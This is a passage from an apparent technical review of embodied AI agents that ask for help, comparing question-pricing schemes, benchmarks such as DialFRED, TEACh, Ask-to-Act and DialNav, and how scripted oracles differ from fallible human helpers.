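| None | 11.6 | 0 |
| One description | 20.6 | 1.00 |
| One description, up to three routes | 22.6 | 2.67 |
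| One description, up to three confirmations | 17.4 | 1.84 |
| One of each | 22.0 | 2.14 |
| One description, no limit on the others | 25.4 | 4.58 |

Here the first question added 9 points, compared with 0.4 for the trained model. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference. In the washing-machine episode, the agent asked what the machine looked like, and the answer included its colour, shape and room. The trained model had learned to ask about one property at a time. The agents also had very different starting points and ways of using an answer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

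Confirmations lowered success by 3 points when the agent's only other help was a description. *SAIN* argues that confirmation helps only after the agent has found plausible objects, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a drop. The cause may be chance or the helper's rule for answering. If two chairs are in view and the agent asks about the wrong one, the helper says yes because the right one is also there, and the agent walks to the wrong chair. Huang and colleagues saw the same misunderstanding between people when the navigator and the helper were looking at the same view but meant different objects.

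### Prices taken from navigation texts

The systems above count every question equally, but Zhao and colleagues set a separate penalty for each kind of question, based on how much the answer typically narrows a search. Each question reduces the credit for a success, as the last column shows.

| Kind of question | Example | Price | Value of a success after one such question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | What does the laptop look like? | 0.182 | 0.83 |
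| Region | Which room is it in? | 0.162 | 0.85 |
| Route | Which way is the study from here? | 0.240 | 0.79 |
| Confirmation | Is this the laptop? | 0.103 | 0.90 |

The values come from five collections of navigation texts, including Room-to-Room's directions and the dialogues in CVDN. Zhao and colleagues took 3,677 texts from each, so that the largest collections wouldn't dominate, and had a language model with 4 billion parameters label all 18,385. The model marked 17 kinds of clue, such as a colour, a room name or a turn. It gave each clue an importance score, classified it by whether it would reduce uncertainty a little or a lot, and ranked the clues within each text.

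A clue's usefulness is a weighted sum of its average importance, the share of its mentions that the model rated highly informative, and the share of texts in which it ranked first. The model rated 90% of mentions of the target's identity highly informative, but only 13% of mentions of colour. Zhao and colleagues then averaged the usefulness of the clues for each kind of question, giving more weight to common clues. Identity and colour both count towards the penalty for asking an appearance question.

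Finally, the researchers rescaled the four averages to a range they chose, so the texts determine how the penalties for questions rank, but not how large those penalties are relative to a success. One small model also produced the underlying labels from written directions. Nobody measured how far an answer narrowed the search in a real building.

The researchers use these prices in a measure called weighted success rate. An episode's score is

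$$\mathbf{1}\{d \le \tau\}\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\Big),$$

where $d$ is the agent's final distance from the target, $\tau$ is the distance that counts as success, and $w_i$ is the price of the $i$th question. The first factor is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the agent finds the laptop after asking one region, one route and one confirmation question, the prices add up to 0.505 and the episode scores 0.60.

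Because the score shrinks by a percentage, this differs from subtracting a fixed penalty. A question priced at $w$ is worth asking when

$$p_1 e^{-w} > p_0.$$

A route question is worth asking only if $p_1$ is at least 1.27 times $p_0$. An agent with a 10% chance of success needs an answer that raises it to about 13%, while an agent with a 60% chance needs one that raises it to 76%. Under a fixed penalty of 0.1, both would need a gain of 10 percentage points. Weighted success therefore penalizes questions less when an agent is likely to fail, and an agent that fails after asking ten questions loses nothing for having asked them.

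### How TANDEM chooses and how well it does

Zhao and colleagues built an agent called TANDEM to work with these prices. At each step, a multimodal language model receives eight overlapping views covering the full circle around the agent and decides whether to ask, move or stop. To move, it picks a view and describes a nearby place, such as the centre of a doorway. A second call to a model marks that place on a grid laid over the view, and an ordinary program carries out the movement. The agent keeps written notes on the areas it has visited, the openings it hasn't tried and the directions it has received.

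TANDEM gives its model the prices and, in its instructions, many rules about what to ask, instead of calculating information gain. The rules tell the model to ask about appearance or region within the first two steps unless it already has that information, for directions at a confusing junction, and for confirmation as soon as a visible object might be the target. Another rule triggers a route question when the agent has moved for several steps without getting close.

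The helper answers only the kind of question asked. It can't mention the room when describing the laptop, and it gives directions in general terms, without coordinates or a sequence of actions. The test used 500 episodes in simulated buildings. Each episode allowed at most 20 steps and ten questions, and the agent had to end within 1.5 m of the right object.

| Agent | Success (%) | Questions per episode | Weighted success (%) |
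|---|---|---|---|
| TANDEM | 35.3 | 3.57 | 21.4 |
| TANDEM without written notes | 28.0 | 3.01 | 18.5 |
| TANDEM without questions | 20.0 | 0 | 14.2 |
| TANDEM without notes or questions | 14.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| GTA, asking freely | 26.7 | 8.25 | 6.4 |
| GTA, with a budget and prices | 26.0 | 3.44 | 15.9 |

GTA, the agent from *One Agent to Guide Them All* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is unrelated to *Good Time to Ask*, the study of agents in AI2-THOR kitchens. When GTA asked freely, the extra questions hardly raised its success rate, so its weighted success fell by more than half.

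TANDEM's questions were more useful. It made about 23 requests for each additional success compared with the version that couldn't ask. That version already had a full description of the target, so most of the gain must have come from directions and confirmations. The version that couldn't ask also travelled only 17.3 m on average, compared with 23.9 m for the full agent, which suggests that it often stopped too early, at the wrong object.

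Most route questions came in long corridors, at junctions and at dead ends, and only 7% came inside a closed room. About two-thirds were about where the target's room was, only one in ten was a direct request for a route, and the rest were about how rooms were connected.

The agent explored less area after an answer about the route than before it, by 22% in easy episodes and 48% in hard ones. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a sign that the agent was less uncertain. But an agent explores less anyway as it gets closer to its target, and they didn't measure how much it would have explored from the same point without asking.

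### Testing the weighted score

The penalty for each type of question depends on how much the answer reveals, not on the helper's effort, because the score is meant to credit agents for finding their own way. A region question carries a larger penalty than a confirmation, even though a person can name a room in one word. To confirm something, the person may have to stop and look at the robot's camera image. Someone who dislikes interruptions would also want a penalty for each interruption.

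Basing each question's penalty on how much information it typically gives also weakens the incentive to ask informative questions. If the shelf question gives 1 bit for a penalty of 0.1 and the colour question gives 2 bits for a penalty of 0.2, both give the same information per unit of penalty, so that measure gives no reason to prefer either. Since the penalties reflect typical answers, an agent can still do better by choosing a question that is unusually informative in its current situation. The main results don't include a version of TANDEM with the same penalty for every question, so they don't show whether varying the penalty improved its choices.

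The weighted scores of the agents without questions raise a more serious problem. By the published formula, and as the appendix confirms, an agent that asks nothing should score the same on weighted and ordinary success. Yet the version of TANDEM without questions has a success rate of 20.0% and a weighted score of 14.2%. The appendix doesn't explain the difference. It fits a charge for the description the agent received at the start, since one appearance question and one region question cost 0.344 together, and

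$$20.0 \times e^{-0.344} \approx 14.2.$$

The same penalty would reduce the 14.0% for the version without notes or questions to 9.9%, close to the reported 10.0%. The match is less exact when success means ending within 3 m of the target, where the penalty gives 34.9% compared with the reported 34.2%.

| Distance that counts as success | TANDEM, weighted (%) | Without questions, as reported (%) | Without questions, by the published formula (%) |
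|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 21.4 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| 3 m | 40.8 | 34.2 | 49.2 |

Without the apparent penalty, TANDEM's lead at 1.5 m would shrink from 7.2 points to 1.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 500 episodes. At 3 m, the version without questions would lead by more than 8 points. Zhao and colleagues prefer the stricter 1.5 m limit because several objects of the same category may lie within 3 m of one another.

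A charge for the description is defensible, because TANDEM is charged when it asks for the same facts. But the comparison is then between two ways of getting information, rather than between asking and not asking, and the formula should include the charge. TANDEM's small lead without the charge also depends on the range chosen for the prices, and would disappear if all four prices were about 15% higher.

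## Asking for help in household and manipulation tasks

An agent doing household tasks can make mistakes that it can't undo, such as slicing the wrong apple. The tasks can also be long. Demonstrations take about 50 steps in ALFRED and about 130 in *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021). If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes about 60% of 50-step tasks but only about 27% of 130-step ones.

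The agent may also be unsure about more things, such as which of two knives to pick up, where to put it, or whether the last step worked. Answers to its questions are harder to generate automatically, too. In navigation, a path planner can always find the best next move, but Shen, Bis and colleagues (2023) point out in *ELBA* that there are often several good ways to do a chore and no single correct next step.

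The room-rearranging agent in *Ask4Help* could hand over control, but most of the agents below receive help only in words and must do the task themselves.

### Asking about a single step

*DialFRED*, which Xiaofeng Gao and colleagues built from ALFRED, tests agents' use of questions on short tasks. ALFRED's tasks follow such regular patterns that a program can do well by recognising the type of task and ignoring the detailed instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore split and combined ALFRED's steps into 25 types of short task, up from eight, and made many of the instructions less explicit, so that "Open the microwave" may require the agent to cross the kitchen first.

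The agent can ask where an object is, what it looks like, or which way to turn. A scripted oracle answers by filling in a template, such as "The fork is behind you on the countertop". One network, the performer, carries out the task. Another, the questioner, takes the instruction and camera image as input and outputs a question type and an object, for example "location" and "fork". It can also ask nothing.

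The questioner first learned by imitating people. For 29,376 short tasks, annotators watched a ten-second video of the scene, read the instruction and picked a question that might help. They then watched a demonstration and answered their own question. Two people did this for each task, and their choices agreed only slightly better than chance (0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so imitation could give the questioner only a rough idea of what to ask.

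The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward when the performer completed the task and small penalties for questions. The performer didn't change. This stage used the validation tasks from seen environments, so only the results from unseen environments are a fair test.

| What the agent asked | Success in unseen environments (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3 | 0 |
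| Every valid question, at the start | 32.0 | 3.24 |
| A random type of question, at the start | 27.9 | 0.81 |
| A random question, when uncertain | 29.5 | 0.52 |
| What the questioner chose, at the start | 32.7 | 0.37 |
| What the questioner chose, every five steps | 33.6 | 0.71 |

Asking one well-chosen question in about a third of the tasks worked as well as asking everything. When Gao and colleagues let the questioner ask after every step and cut the penalties, success rose only from 33.6% to 34.7%, but the agent asked 21.4 questions per task, which works out to nearly 1,900 extra questions for each extra success.

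The large gain over the agent that asked nothing is harder to interpret. The questioner averaged 0.37 questions per task, so it asked in at most 37% of tasks, and the answers would have had to turn about two-fifths of those from failures into successes to explain the whole gain. This is possible, but the agent that asked nothing also had a different performer, which had trained without answers. Training with answers may have taught the other performer more about the objects, even for tasks in which the questioner asked nothing. The comparison doesn't include that performer without questions, so we don't know how much of the gain came from asking.

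Most of the useful questions were about location, which made up 65% of the questioner's choices and 72% of people's. When the oracle left half of the location questions unanswered, the questioner learned to ask for directions more often, and its success rate fell only to 32.2%.

### Whole chores and human dialogue

For *TEACh*, Padmakumar and colleagues paired people online and gave them entire chores to do in AI2-THOR. One person, the Commander, could see the task, a map and the locations of objects, but couldn't touch anything. The other, the Follower, controlled the simulated robot but didn't know the task. They could type to each other at any time. The dataset contains 3,047 successful sessions with about 14 messages each. The Follower took an average of 52 actions to water a plant and 295 to prepare breakfast.

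People failed in about a quarter of their attempts at TEACh tasks, sometimes because of problems with the simulator or the connection. Some of the tasks also need ingenuity. To boil a potato, for example, the Follower has to fill a pot with water, which may mean carrying the water in a cup because the pot is too big for the sink. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* explains that ALFRED has no such cases because its designers dropped every scene that a planning program couldn't solve, whereas TEACh's designers dropped only those that people couldn't solve.

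These cases are difficult for hand-written rules. Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours on a pair of hand-written programs that played Commander and Follower. The programs completed 24.4% of the tasks, but they never boiled a potato or made toast, a sandwich or breakfast. A trained network was given a shorter task, which was to continue a chore partway through, using the conversation so far. It completed 5.0% of these tasks in unseen rooms. A version without the conversation completed 4.2%, so the network made little use of what people had said. These models are old, but *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) still uses the dataset, TEACh, to test agents on a continual stream of tasks.

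The network learned from questions that people had asked, but it couldn't ask its own. Shen and colleagues added this ability in *ELBA*. Before each action, their agent assigns probabilities to the possible actions and objects, and it considers asking if the entropy of either distribution is above a threshold. They also tried a measure of doubt that treats the agent's top choice as correct and calculates how strongly training on it would push the network's internal state. The push is small if the top choice already has a probability of 0.95, and usually much larger if it has only 0.40.

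To decide what to ask, the agent works backwards from possible answers:

1. A planner predicts the next steps of the chore, such as "Pickup potato".
2. The program takes the steps and the objects in them as possible answers, and a language model writes a question for each.
3. The program adds template questions similar to those in *DialFRED*.
4. Another network scores how well each question and answer fit the situation, and the agent picks one of the best pairs.
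5. The agent tries out the answer and "asks" the question only if the answer reduces its doubt.

The last step couldn't work with a person, because the agent has to know the answer before it decides to ask. The free-form answers also come from the agent's own planner, so only the template questions about location, appearance and direction bring in new information from the simulator. Answering its own questions may help the agent organise what it knows, but it can't tell the agent which mug its owner wants.

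With the entropy rule, the agent's success rate rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.7% in unseen rooms and from 15.1% to 15.8% in seen ones. In seen rooms, the share of individual conditions it met for finishing a chore also rose, from 15.7% to 19.2%. When the agent could use only the template questions, its success rate in unseen rooms stayed at 4.9%.

The agent asked 44 questions per task, compared with 102 on a fixed schedule of one every three steps, although the fixed schedule led to slightly more success in seen rooms. Human Followers wrote only about five messages per session. Some of the agent's questions also came at the wrong time. In one episode, it had to put all the salt shakers in a cabinet and asked what colour the cabinet was before it had picked up a shaker.

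### Teaching an agent which questions are useful

No reward in *ELBA*'s training depended on whether a question had led to the right object. Ramrakhya and colleagues built their fetching task, Ask-to-Act, around that link between asking and finding the right object. For example, someone says "Bring the cup and place it on coffee table", and the agent finds two red cups, a white one and two green ones. It can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size. The task uses 63 simulated homes for training and 20 for testing.

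The agent is a multimodal language model with half a billion parameters. At each step, it writes either a question or the name of one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple or going to the coffee table. Questions tend to get lower probabilities because they are longer than skill names. KnowNo avoided this problem with lettered options. Ramrakhya and colleagues instead averaged the log probabilities of the tokens, so that questions were not penalized for their length.

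The difficult part was the reward, because a question is useful only in relation to the scene and the earlier answers. If all the cups are on one table, asking whether the cup is on the table reveals nothing, while asking whether it is red may settle the matter. Before training, a language model, Llama 3, received a text description of each scene and the identity of the target. It then listed the milestones for the task and all the best sequences of questions. During training, a program only had to check the agent's behaviour against these lists. The reward at each step was

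$$r_t = 10\,s + 2.5\,m + \frac{u}{K} - 0.05\,x - 0.01.$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the agent has just completed the task, $m$ is 1 if it has reached a milestone, $u$ is 1 if it has asked a useful question, and $x$ is 1 if it has asked a question beyond its allowance. Each is otherwise 0. $K$ is the minimum number of questions the task requires, which was also the normal allowance. If the task needs three questions, each useful one earns 0.33, and further questions earn nothing.

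Each question beyond the allowance lowers the reward by 0.06, including the penalty for the step, while success adds 10. Even without counting milestones, an extra question raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. This helps explain why the agent asked more questions than it needed to.

The next table compares the trained agent with other versions of it and with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The new tasks are harder than those in training, and some have three or four similar objects instead of two.

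| Agent | Success in new scenes (%) | Success on new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the full reward | 89.8 | 65.2 |
| Trained without the ability to ask | 33.7 | 22.4 |
| Trained with rewards for milestones only | 34.9 | 16.5 |
| Trained with a reward for success only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random choice of object, perfect planning | 37.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o with examples and a text record of what it has found | 61.8 | 49.2 |
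| GPT-4o with examples and a full text description | 96.2 | 94.7 |

Without questions, the trained agent did about as well as a program that picks one of the cups at random. The agent rewarded only for milestones did no better in new scenes, although it asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions. It had learned to ask questions but not to choose useful ones, which supports rewarding useful questions directly.

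GPT-4o hardly ever failed when it had a few examples and a complete description of the scene. Choosing the questions is therefore fairly easy for a language model that knows which objects are there. Most of the difficulty is in exploring the home and recognising the objects. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its poor results with images are weak evidence about current models.

Success rates alone overstate how well the trained agent does on new tasks. Ramrakhya and colleagues also calculated a score that divides each success by 1 plus the number of missing, surplus and irrelevant questions. An agent that succeeds after asking the two questions it needed and one irrelevant one scores 0.5. On new tasks, the trained agent averaged 32.4%, while GPT-4o with its own text record averaged 32.2%. The trained agent succeeded much more often but asked more unnecessary questions.

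This was possible because the questions took only three fixed forms, so Llama 3 could identify the good ones in advance. Ramrakhya and colleagues expect its judgments to be less accurate for open-ended questions, and judging those would also require running a language model throughout tens of millions of training steps.

### Doubt in policies that output motor commands

Ramrakhya and colleagues call their agent a vision-language-action model, a term that also covers models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot arm movements. Their agent instead uses skills that always work, which they provided because learning to move and to converse together would have required very long episodes. Its results therefore don't show that a policy that outputs motor commands can learn when to ask.

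Uncertainty is harder in principle to detect in a policy that outputs motor commands, because the entropy and threshold rules in earlier sections need a list of distinct actions with probabilities. Some policies produce their commands piece by piece from a fixed vocabulary, which gives a probability for every piece. But entropy is the same whether a policy gives equal probability to two gripper positions a centimetre apart or to two mugs at opposite ends of the table, and the robot needs to ask for help only in the second case.

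Other policies output numbers without probabilities. If such a policy is trained to minimise squared error, the second measure in *ELBA* fails because it treats the policy's own output as correct. The error is then zero, and so is the gradient that would update the network.

If the policy generates its commands with some randomness, a designer could sample several and measure how much they differ. A wide spread might mean the commands would send the arm to different mugs, or only that it could grasp the same mug from the left or the right. To ask a sensible question, the robot would have to connect the spread to the objects in view and then express the uncertainty in words. The Ask-to-Act agent avoids this step by selecting among named skills, because each option already names its object.

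### Finding the ambiguity in the scene

GPT-4o's success with a full text description suggests another approach, giving an untrained planner a better record of the scene. *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this with SG-CoT, a method that uses a scene graph to record objects' properties and relations. A plain list of objects, like the one KnowNo's planner receives, isn't enough to identify "the block inside the red bowl".

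A vision-language model produces the graph from a camera image. The planner, a language model, is given the instruction, the names of the objects and the kinds of relation in the graph, and has to look up everything else. In one example, it is told to move the block from the red bowl to the green one. It looks up red bowls and finds two. It then looks up their contents, finds a yellow block in one and a blue block in the other, and asks which block the person means. After the person answers, it checks that there is only one green bowl and moves the block.

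Rana and colleagues tested three sources of ambiguity on a simulated table: two objects that match the instruction, a missing object, and a vague instruction such as "place something over the green bowl". They ran 100 trials of each and 100 with clear instructions. They compared SG-CoT with several earlier methods. The strongest of these was Inner Monologue, which feeds observations back to the language model as it plans. The figures below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

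| Source of ambiguity | Detected, SG-CoT (%) | Detected, Inner Monologue (%) | Completed, SG-CoT (%) | Completed, Inner Monologue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching objects | 77 | 70 | 51 | 62 |
| Missing object | 96 | 81 | 86 | 48 |
| Vague instruction | 99 | 95 | 98 | 93 |
| Overall, including clear instructions | 80 | 76 | 78 | 68 |

Duplicates were the hardest to notice because the robot can pick up either object. When the object is missing, the problem is obvious because the robot has nothing to pick up.

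SG-CoT detected duplicates more often than Inner Monologue but completed fewer of those tasks, possibly because of the scoring. When the robot asks for help, it must also label the type of ambiguity. It receives the missing detail only if the label is correct. Otherwise the trial ends in failure, even if the robot detected the two red blocks. Because the outcome depends on the label, the wording of the question hardly matters, and the completion rate is weak evidence that a person would have understood it.

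The overall row also suggests that SG-CoT may often ask unnecessary questions. For clear instructions, "detected" means that the robot carried out the right actions. If the overall figure is the plain average of the four groups, SG-CoT handled only about 48% of the clear instructions correctly, even though it eventually completed about 77% of them. By the same calculation, Inner Monologue handled 58% correctly.

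The planner completed 78% of the tasks when it looked things up in the graph step by step, but only 39% when it received the whole graph at once. With the lookups but without the relations between objects, it completed 44%. The method is slower than Inner Monologue because it calls the language model about four times per task instead of twice and gives it about nine times as much text per call.

The helper can also be another robot. In a second test, two robot arms each saw their own part of the table and a shared area in the middle. If one couldn't find the blue block, it could ask the other, which might see the block and move it to the shared area. SG-CoT succeeded in 75% of 200 trials, compared with 59% for the next best method. Both experiments took place in simulation, where the objects are simple and easy to recognise. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that in a real room, the vision-language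 model may add relations that don't exist.

### Vague requests and a person's habits

A robot can't tell from a scene graph what someone means by "help me with the laundry". In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), the robot suggests a specific task based on what the person usually does alone and what they usually ask for, so the person doesn't have to do the explaining that an open question would require.

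The robot watches the person through its camera, and a vision-language model rates how demanding each task is. At home, it uses 15 criteria, including strength, reaching overhead, bending down and memory. A small statistical model learns which demands distinguish the tasks the person hands over from the ones they do themselves. If someone puts away light items but asks the robot to carry heavy ones, the model learns that they prefer help with lifting. It uses only observations from the past seven days, so it can adapt if the person's health changes.

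When a person makes a vague request, a larger model proposes up to ten tasks and scores how relevant each is to the scene and recent events. The robot multiplies each task's relevance score by its preference score. Suppose starting the washer scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for preference, while picking up a sock from the floor scores 0.7 for relevance and 0.8 for preference. The products are 0.27 and 0.56, so the robot offers to pick up the sock. The person can accept or refuse, which takes less effort than describing the task.

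Aliasghari and Nejat tested this on videos of three patterns of behaviour, which all ended with the same laundry request. The robot most often suggested fetching a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer for the person who had asked for help with reaching high, picking up a sock from the floor for the one who had asked for help with bending down, and fetching the detergent for the one who had asked for help with heavy lifting.

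At least one of the top two suggestions fitted both the person's habits and the laundry task in 9, 10 and 10 out of ten trials. Without the preference score, neither suggestion fitted the person's habits in seven of the reaching trials and six of the lifting trials. The suggestions took 56 to 76 seconds to produce on average. When the models reasoned less, the suggestions took 20 to 24 seconds, but at least one fitted both the habits and the task in 8, 10 and 7 trials.

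These results come from a handful of arranged situations, and the research team itself judged which suggestions were sensible. No independent users said whether the robot had guessed what they wanted. The method also assumes that people ask for help with tasks they find demanding, so the robot could guess wrong when someone hands over a task because it is boring.

*PARAssist* also ran on a physical robot, unlike *DialFRED*, *ELBA*, Ask-to-Act and SG-CoT. In two staged scenes at a university reception desk, members of the research team played the receptionist, the students and an instructor. Two classrooms needed for an exam were unexpectedly occupied, and the receptionist asked the robot to make an announcement without saying where. In one scene, the receptionist had previously asked for help with long walks, and the robot chose the distant classroom. In the other, the receptionist had asked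 for help remembering class schedules, and the robot announced a schedule change in a different room. The robot only had to travel and speak, so these tests provide no evidence about asking for help while handling objects. KnowNo's trials with real robot arms are more relevant to manipulation.

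## Scripted oracles compared with fallible human helpers

Most of the results so far come from agents whose helper was a scripted oracle, a program that knows the map, the agent's position and the target's location. It answers immediately and correctly, however many questions the agent asks. Chi and colleagues used one in *Just Ask* and acknowledge that this works only in a simulator, because people make mistakes when they give step-by-step directions.

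Researchers still have good reasons to use a scripted oracle. The agents in *Good Time to Ask* trained for 10 million steps. An agent that asked for help on a quarter of those steps would need 2.5 million answers, and a person who took ten seconds over each would have to work full time for more than three years. A scripted oracle also makes comparisons fair, since two agents that ask in the same place get the same answer. Researchers can also make its answers worse by a known amount, which is hard to do with a person.

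The trouble is that an agent adapts to whatever helper it trains with. Each assumption can encourage a habit that works badly with people.

| What the oracle assumes | What the agent may learn | What can go wrong with a person |
|---|---|---|
| It knows where the agent is | To ask without describing its surroundings | The directions start from the wrong place |
| It knows the target | To accept directions without checking what they lead to | The person has a different cup in mind |
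| It knows the whole map | To expect a complete route from anywhere | The person knows only part of the building |
| It answers at once | To ask only when it is already stuck | The robot blocks a hallway while it waits |
| It is never wrong | To follow an answer that its camera contradicts | One slip sends the robot the wrong way |
| It never tires | To ask again instead of looking or remembering | The person stops answering |

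Experiments have already shown some of these habits, such as the dependence on a constant helper in *Good Time to Ask*. The helpers in *Help, Anna!* know only certain routes, which removes one assumption, but they still never refuse a request.

### Wrong answers in *Just Ask*

Chi and colleagues tested what happens when the helper is sometimes wrong. With probability $C$, the oracle replaces the correct direction with another one available from the same spot. It doesn't choose evenly among the wrong directions. The chance of picking direction $i$ is

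$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-|\theta_i - \theta^*|}}{\sum_{j} e^{-|\theta_j - \theta^*|}},$$

where $\theta^*$ is the correct heading and the sum covers only the wrong ones. Suppose the wrong doors are 30°, 90° and 180° away from the right one. With angles in radians, a mistaken helper picks the nearest wrong door about 70% of the time, the next 25% and the opposite one 5%. The idea is that people who get a direction wrong are usually nearly right.

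The researchers tried this on the two agents that asked most, one with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and the other with a learned ask action and a penalty of 0.1 per request. The results are for unseen buildings, where an agent that never asks succeeds 47.1% of the time.

| Wrong answers (%) | Threshold agent: success (%) | Threshold agent: questions per episode | Learned agent: success (%) | Learned agent: questions per episode |
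|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.7 | 1.99 | 73.2 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 74.3 | 1.99 | 73.1 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 68.8 | 1.99 | 73.1 | 2.69 |
| 30 | 61.9 | 1.99 | 73.2 | 3.55 |
| 40 | 56.2 | 1.94 | 72.2 | 4.44 |

The threshold agent's success rate fell by about 6 percentage points for every extra 10% of wrong answers. It kept asking at the same rate because its rule uses only the current action probabilities. The learned agent's success rate barely fell, but it asked more than twice as many questions at the highest error rate. Its lead therefore depends on a helper who is willing to answer the extra questions. With perfect answers, its average gain over an agent that never asks was 13.6 points per question. With 40% wrong answers, the gain was 5.7 points per question.

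Chi and colleagues consider the learned agent's behaviour more suitable for a real product. That is reasonable if success matters most, but two features of the test make it easier to recover from errors than it would be with people. Each answer covers only one move, so the next answer can correct a mistake. The oracle's errors are also independent of one another, so asking again usually brings a correct answer, whereas someone who has forgotten that the study is upstairs will probably give the same wrong directions twice.

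### How errors change the value of asking

The rule for when to ask needs a small change once answers can be wrong. Let $e$ be the error rate, $p_r$ the chance of success after a right answer and $p_w$ the chance after a wrong one. As before, $p_0$ is the agent's chance alone and $c$ the penalty for asking. The agent should ask when

$$(1-e)(p_r - p_0) - e\,(p_0 - p_w) > c.$$

Suppose the agent looking for a towel has a 0.4 chance of success alone. A right answer raises the chance to 0.7, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.2 by sending the agent to the far end of the house. The penalty for asking is 0.1. With a perfect helper, the gain is 0.30, or 0.20 after the penalty. If one answer in five is wrong, the average gain is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20, or 0.10 after the penalty, which is half the net gain with a perfect helper. At a 40% error rate, the net gain is zero, so asking is no longer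 worthwhile. If a wrong answer did no harm and left the chance at 0.4, asking would be worthwhile up to an error rate of about 67%.

Helper errors matter even more when the agent is fairly capable. An agent with a 0.55 chance of succeeding alone should ask a perfect helper, since the gain of 0.15 exceeds the penalty for asking. If the helper is wrong 20% of the time, the gain falls to 0.05 and the agent should carry on alone, but an agent trained with a perfect oracle would still ask.

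The agent could also ask until two answers agree. If there are only two possible answers and errors are independent, it ends up with the right one 89.6% of the time, after an average of 2.32 questions. This raises the chance of success from 0.60 to about 0.65, so the 1.32 extra questions are worth asking only if the penalty for each is below about 0.036 of the difference in reward between success and failure. In *Just Ask*, that difference is 4 points, so a penalty of 0.1 points per question is 0.025 of it, and asking again can make sense. But asking again doesn't help if the helper repeats the same mistake.

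### What people say when they can see everything

*Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2019) presents CVDN, a dataset of 2,050 conversations in which one person helps another through a scanned building. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One worker, the Navigator, moved through the building with only a hint that fit two to four rooms, such as "The goal room contains a plant". The other, the Oracle, could see the Navigator's view. When the Navigator asked a question, the Oracle could watch an animation of the next five moves on the shortest path before typing a reply.

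These human helpers had much the same information as a scripted oracle. They knew the Navigator's position and the correct next moves, and mainly had to put what they saw into words, but they still made mistakes. In a sample of 100 conversations, 12.5% included a repair, where someone tried to correct a mistake. In one case, the Oracle apologised for having said left instead of right. Such a mix-up can send an agent the opposite way, which is the rarest kind of error in *Just Ask*'s model.

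People's messages also depended on context. In 13% of the conversations, some message made sense only with the question before it. For example, an Oracle answered "ya" when asked whether to turn left down the hallway. In 14%, a message relied on where the Navigator had already been, such as a reply that the Navigator had been in the right area but left it. Two-thirds of the Oracles' messages used directions relative to the Navigator's position and heading. A scripted oracle's reply, by contrast, usually stands on its own, so training with one doesn't teach an agent to remember the conversation.

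The Navigators often asked questions that gave no specific information, such as "Ok, now where?" Thomason and colleagues put 22.7% of the Navigators' messages in this category, but only 6% of conversations contain such messages. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the exact rate is doubtful. The Navigators had little reason to write better questions, since the helper could already see everything.

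Navigators also went beyond the directions they were given. They moved an average of 6.6 steps between exchanges, compared with 4.4 in the planner's animations, because they often used their own sense of the layout to continue. This affects what an agent can learn from the data. Thomason and colleagues trained a network on three versions of the routes and measured how much closer it got to the goal in unseen test buildings. It got 1.25 m closer on average when trained on the planner's moves and 2.11 m closer when trained on the human Navigators' moves. It did best, at 2.35 m, when trained on the Navigator's route if that passed through the end of the planner's route, and on the planner's route otherwise. Some of this difference may come from the planner's limit of five moves, which taught the network to stop early.

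Even these conversations probably overstate how helpful people are. Partners rated each other after every successful task, and workers whose average fell below 4 out of 5 could not take further tasks. The helpers were also paid to concentrate, unlike a family member watching television.

### A guide who has to find the agent first

*DialNav* drops the assumption that the helper knows where the agent is. Its guide has a map of the building and knows the goal but can't see the agent, so it has to work out the agent's position from what the agent writes before giving directions. *DialNav* argues that when a helper knows everything, the content of a question doesn't matter, because even "help" gets a perfect answer.

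The conversations between people changed accordingly. The Navigator described the scene in 97% of first exchanges. One reported a grey bedroom with a patterned bedspread, a sofa facing a television and two big windows. Questions averaged 28 words and answers 42. The guides tended to describe as much of the route as they could, because finding the Navigator again took effort. There were fewer than two exchanges per episode. In 15% of first exchanges, the guide asked for more detail, for instance because several rooms had the same kind of fireplace.

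The guides could also be wrong about where the Navigator was. One told a Navigator at a swimming pool to turn right twice to reach a pair of spa rooms, but the Navigator saw a concierge desk instead. The guide then checked whether there were two pools and started again from the larger one.

The related task of locating someone from a written description is hard for people. In *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation*, they chose the exact viewpoint 48% of the time in one set of buildings and 56% in another, with average errors of 6.0 m and 3.2 m. An error of 3 m can make the helper place the Navigator on the wrong side of a wall, and the directions may then begin with a door that isn't on the Navigator's side.

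#### How much a wrong position costs

*DialNav* also tests trained networks as both Navigator and guide. It compares a Navigator that can't ask, one whose guide estimates the Navigator's position, and one whose guide receives the true position. The last is close to the usual scripted oracle, although a network still writes the answers.

| Help | Seen buildings: success (%) | Unseen validation buildings: success (%) | Unseen test buildings: success (%) |
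|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| Guide estimates the position | 27.0 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Guide receives the true position | 31.4 | 19.8 | 17.3 |

Errors about the position lowered success by 4 to 6 percentage points. In unseen buildings, asking for help raised success by more than 4 points when the agent used the true position. With an estimated position, the agent did slightly worse than one that couldn't ask, though that small difference could be due to chance.

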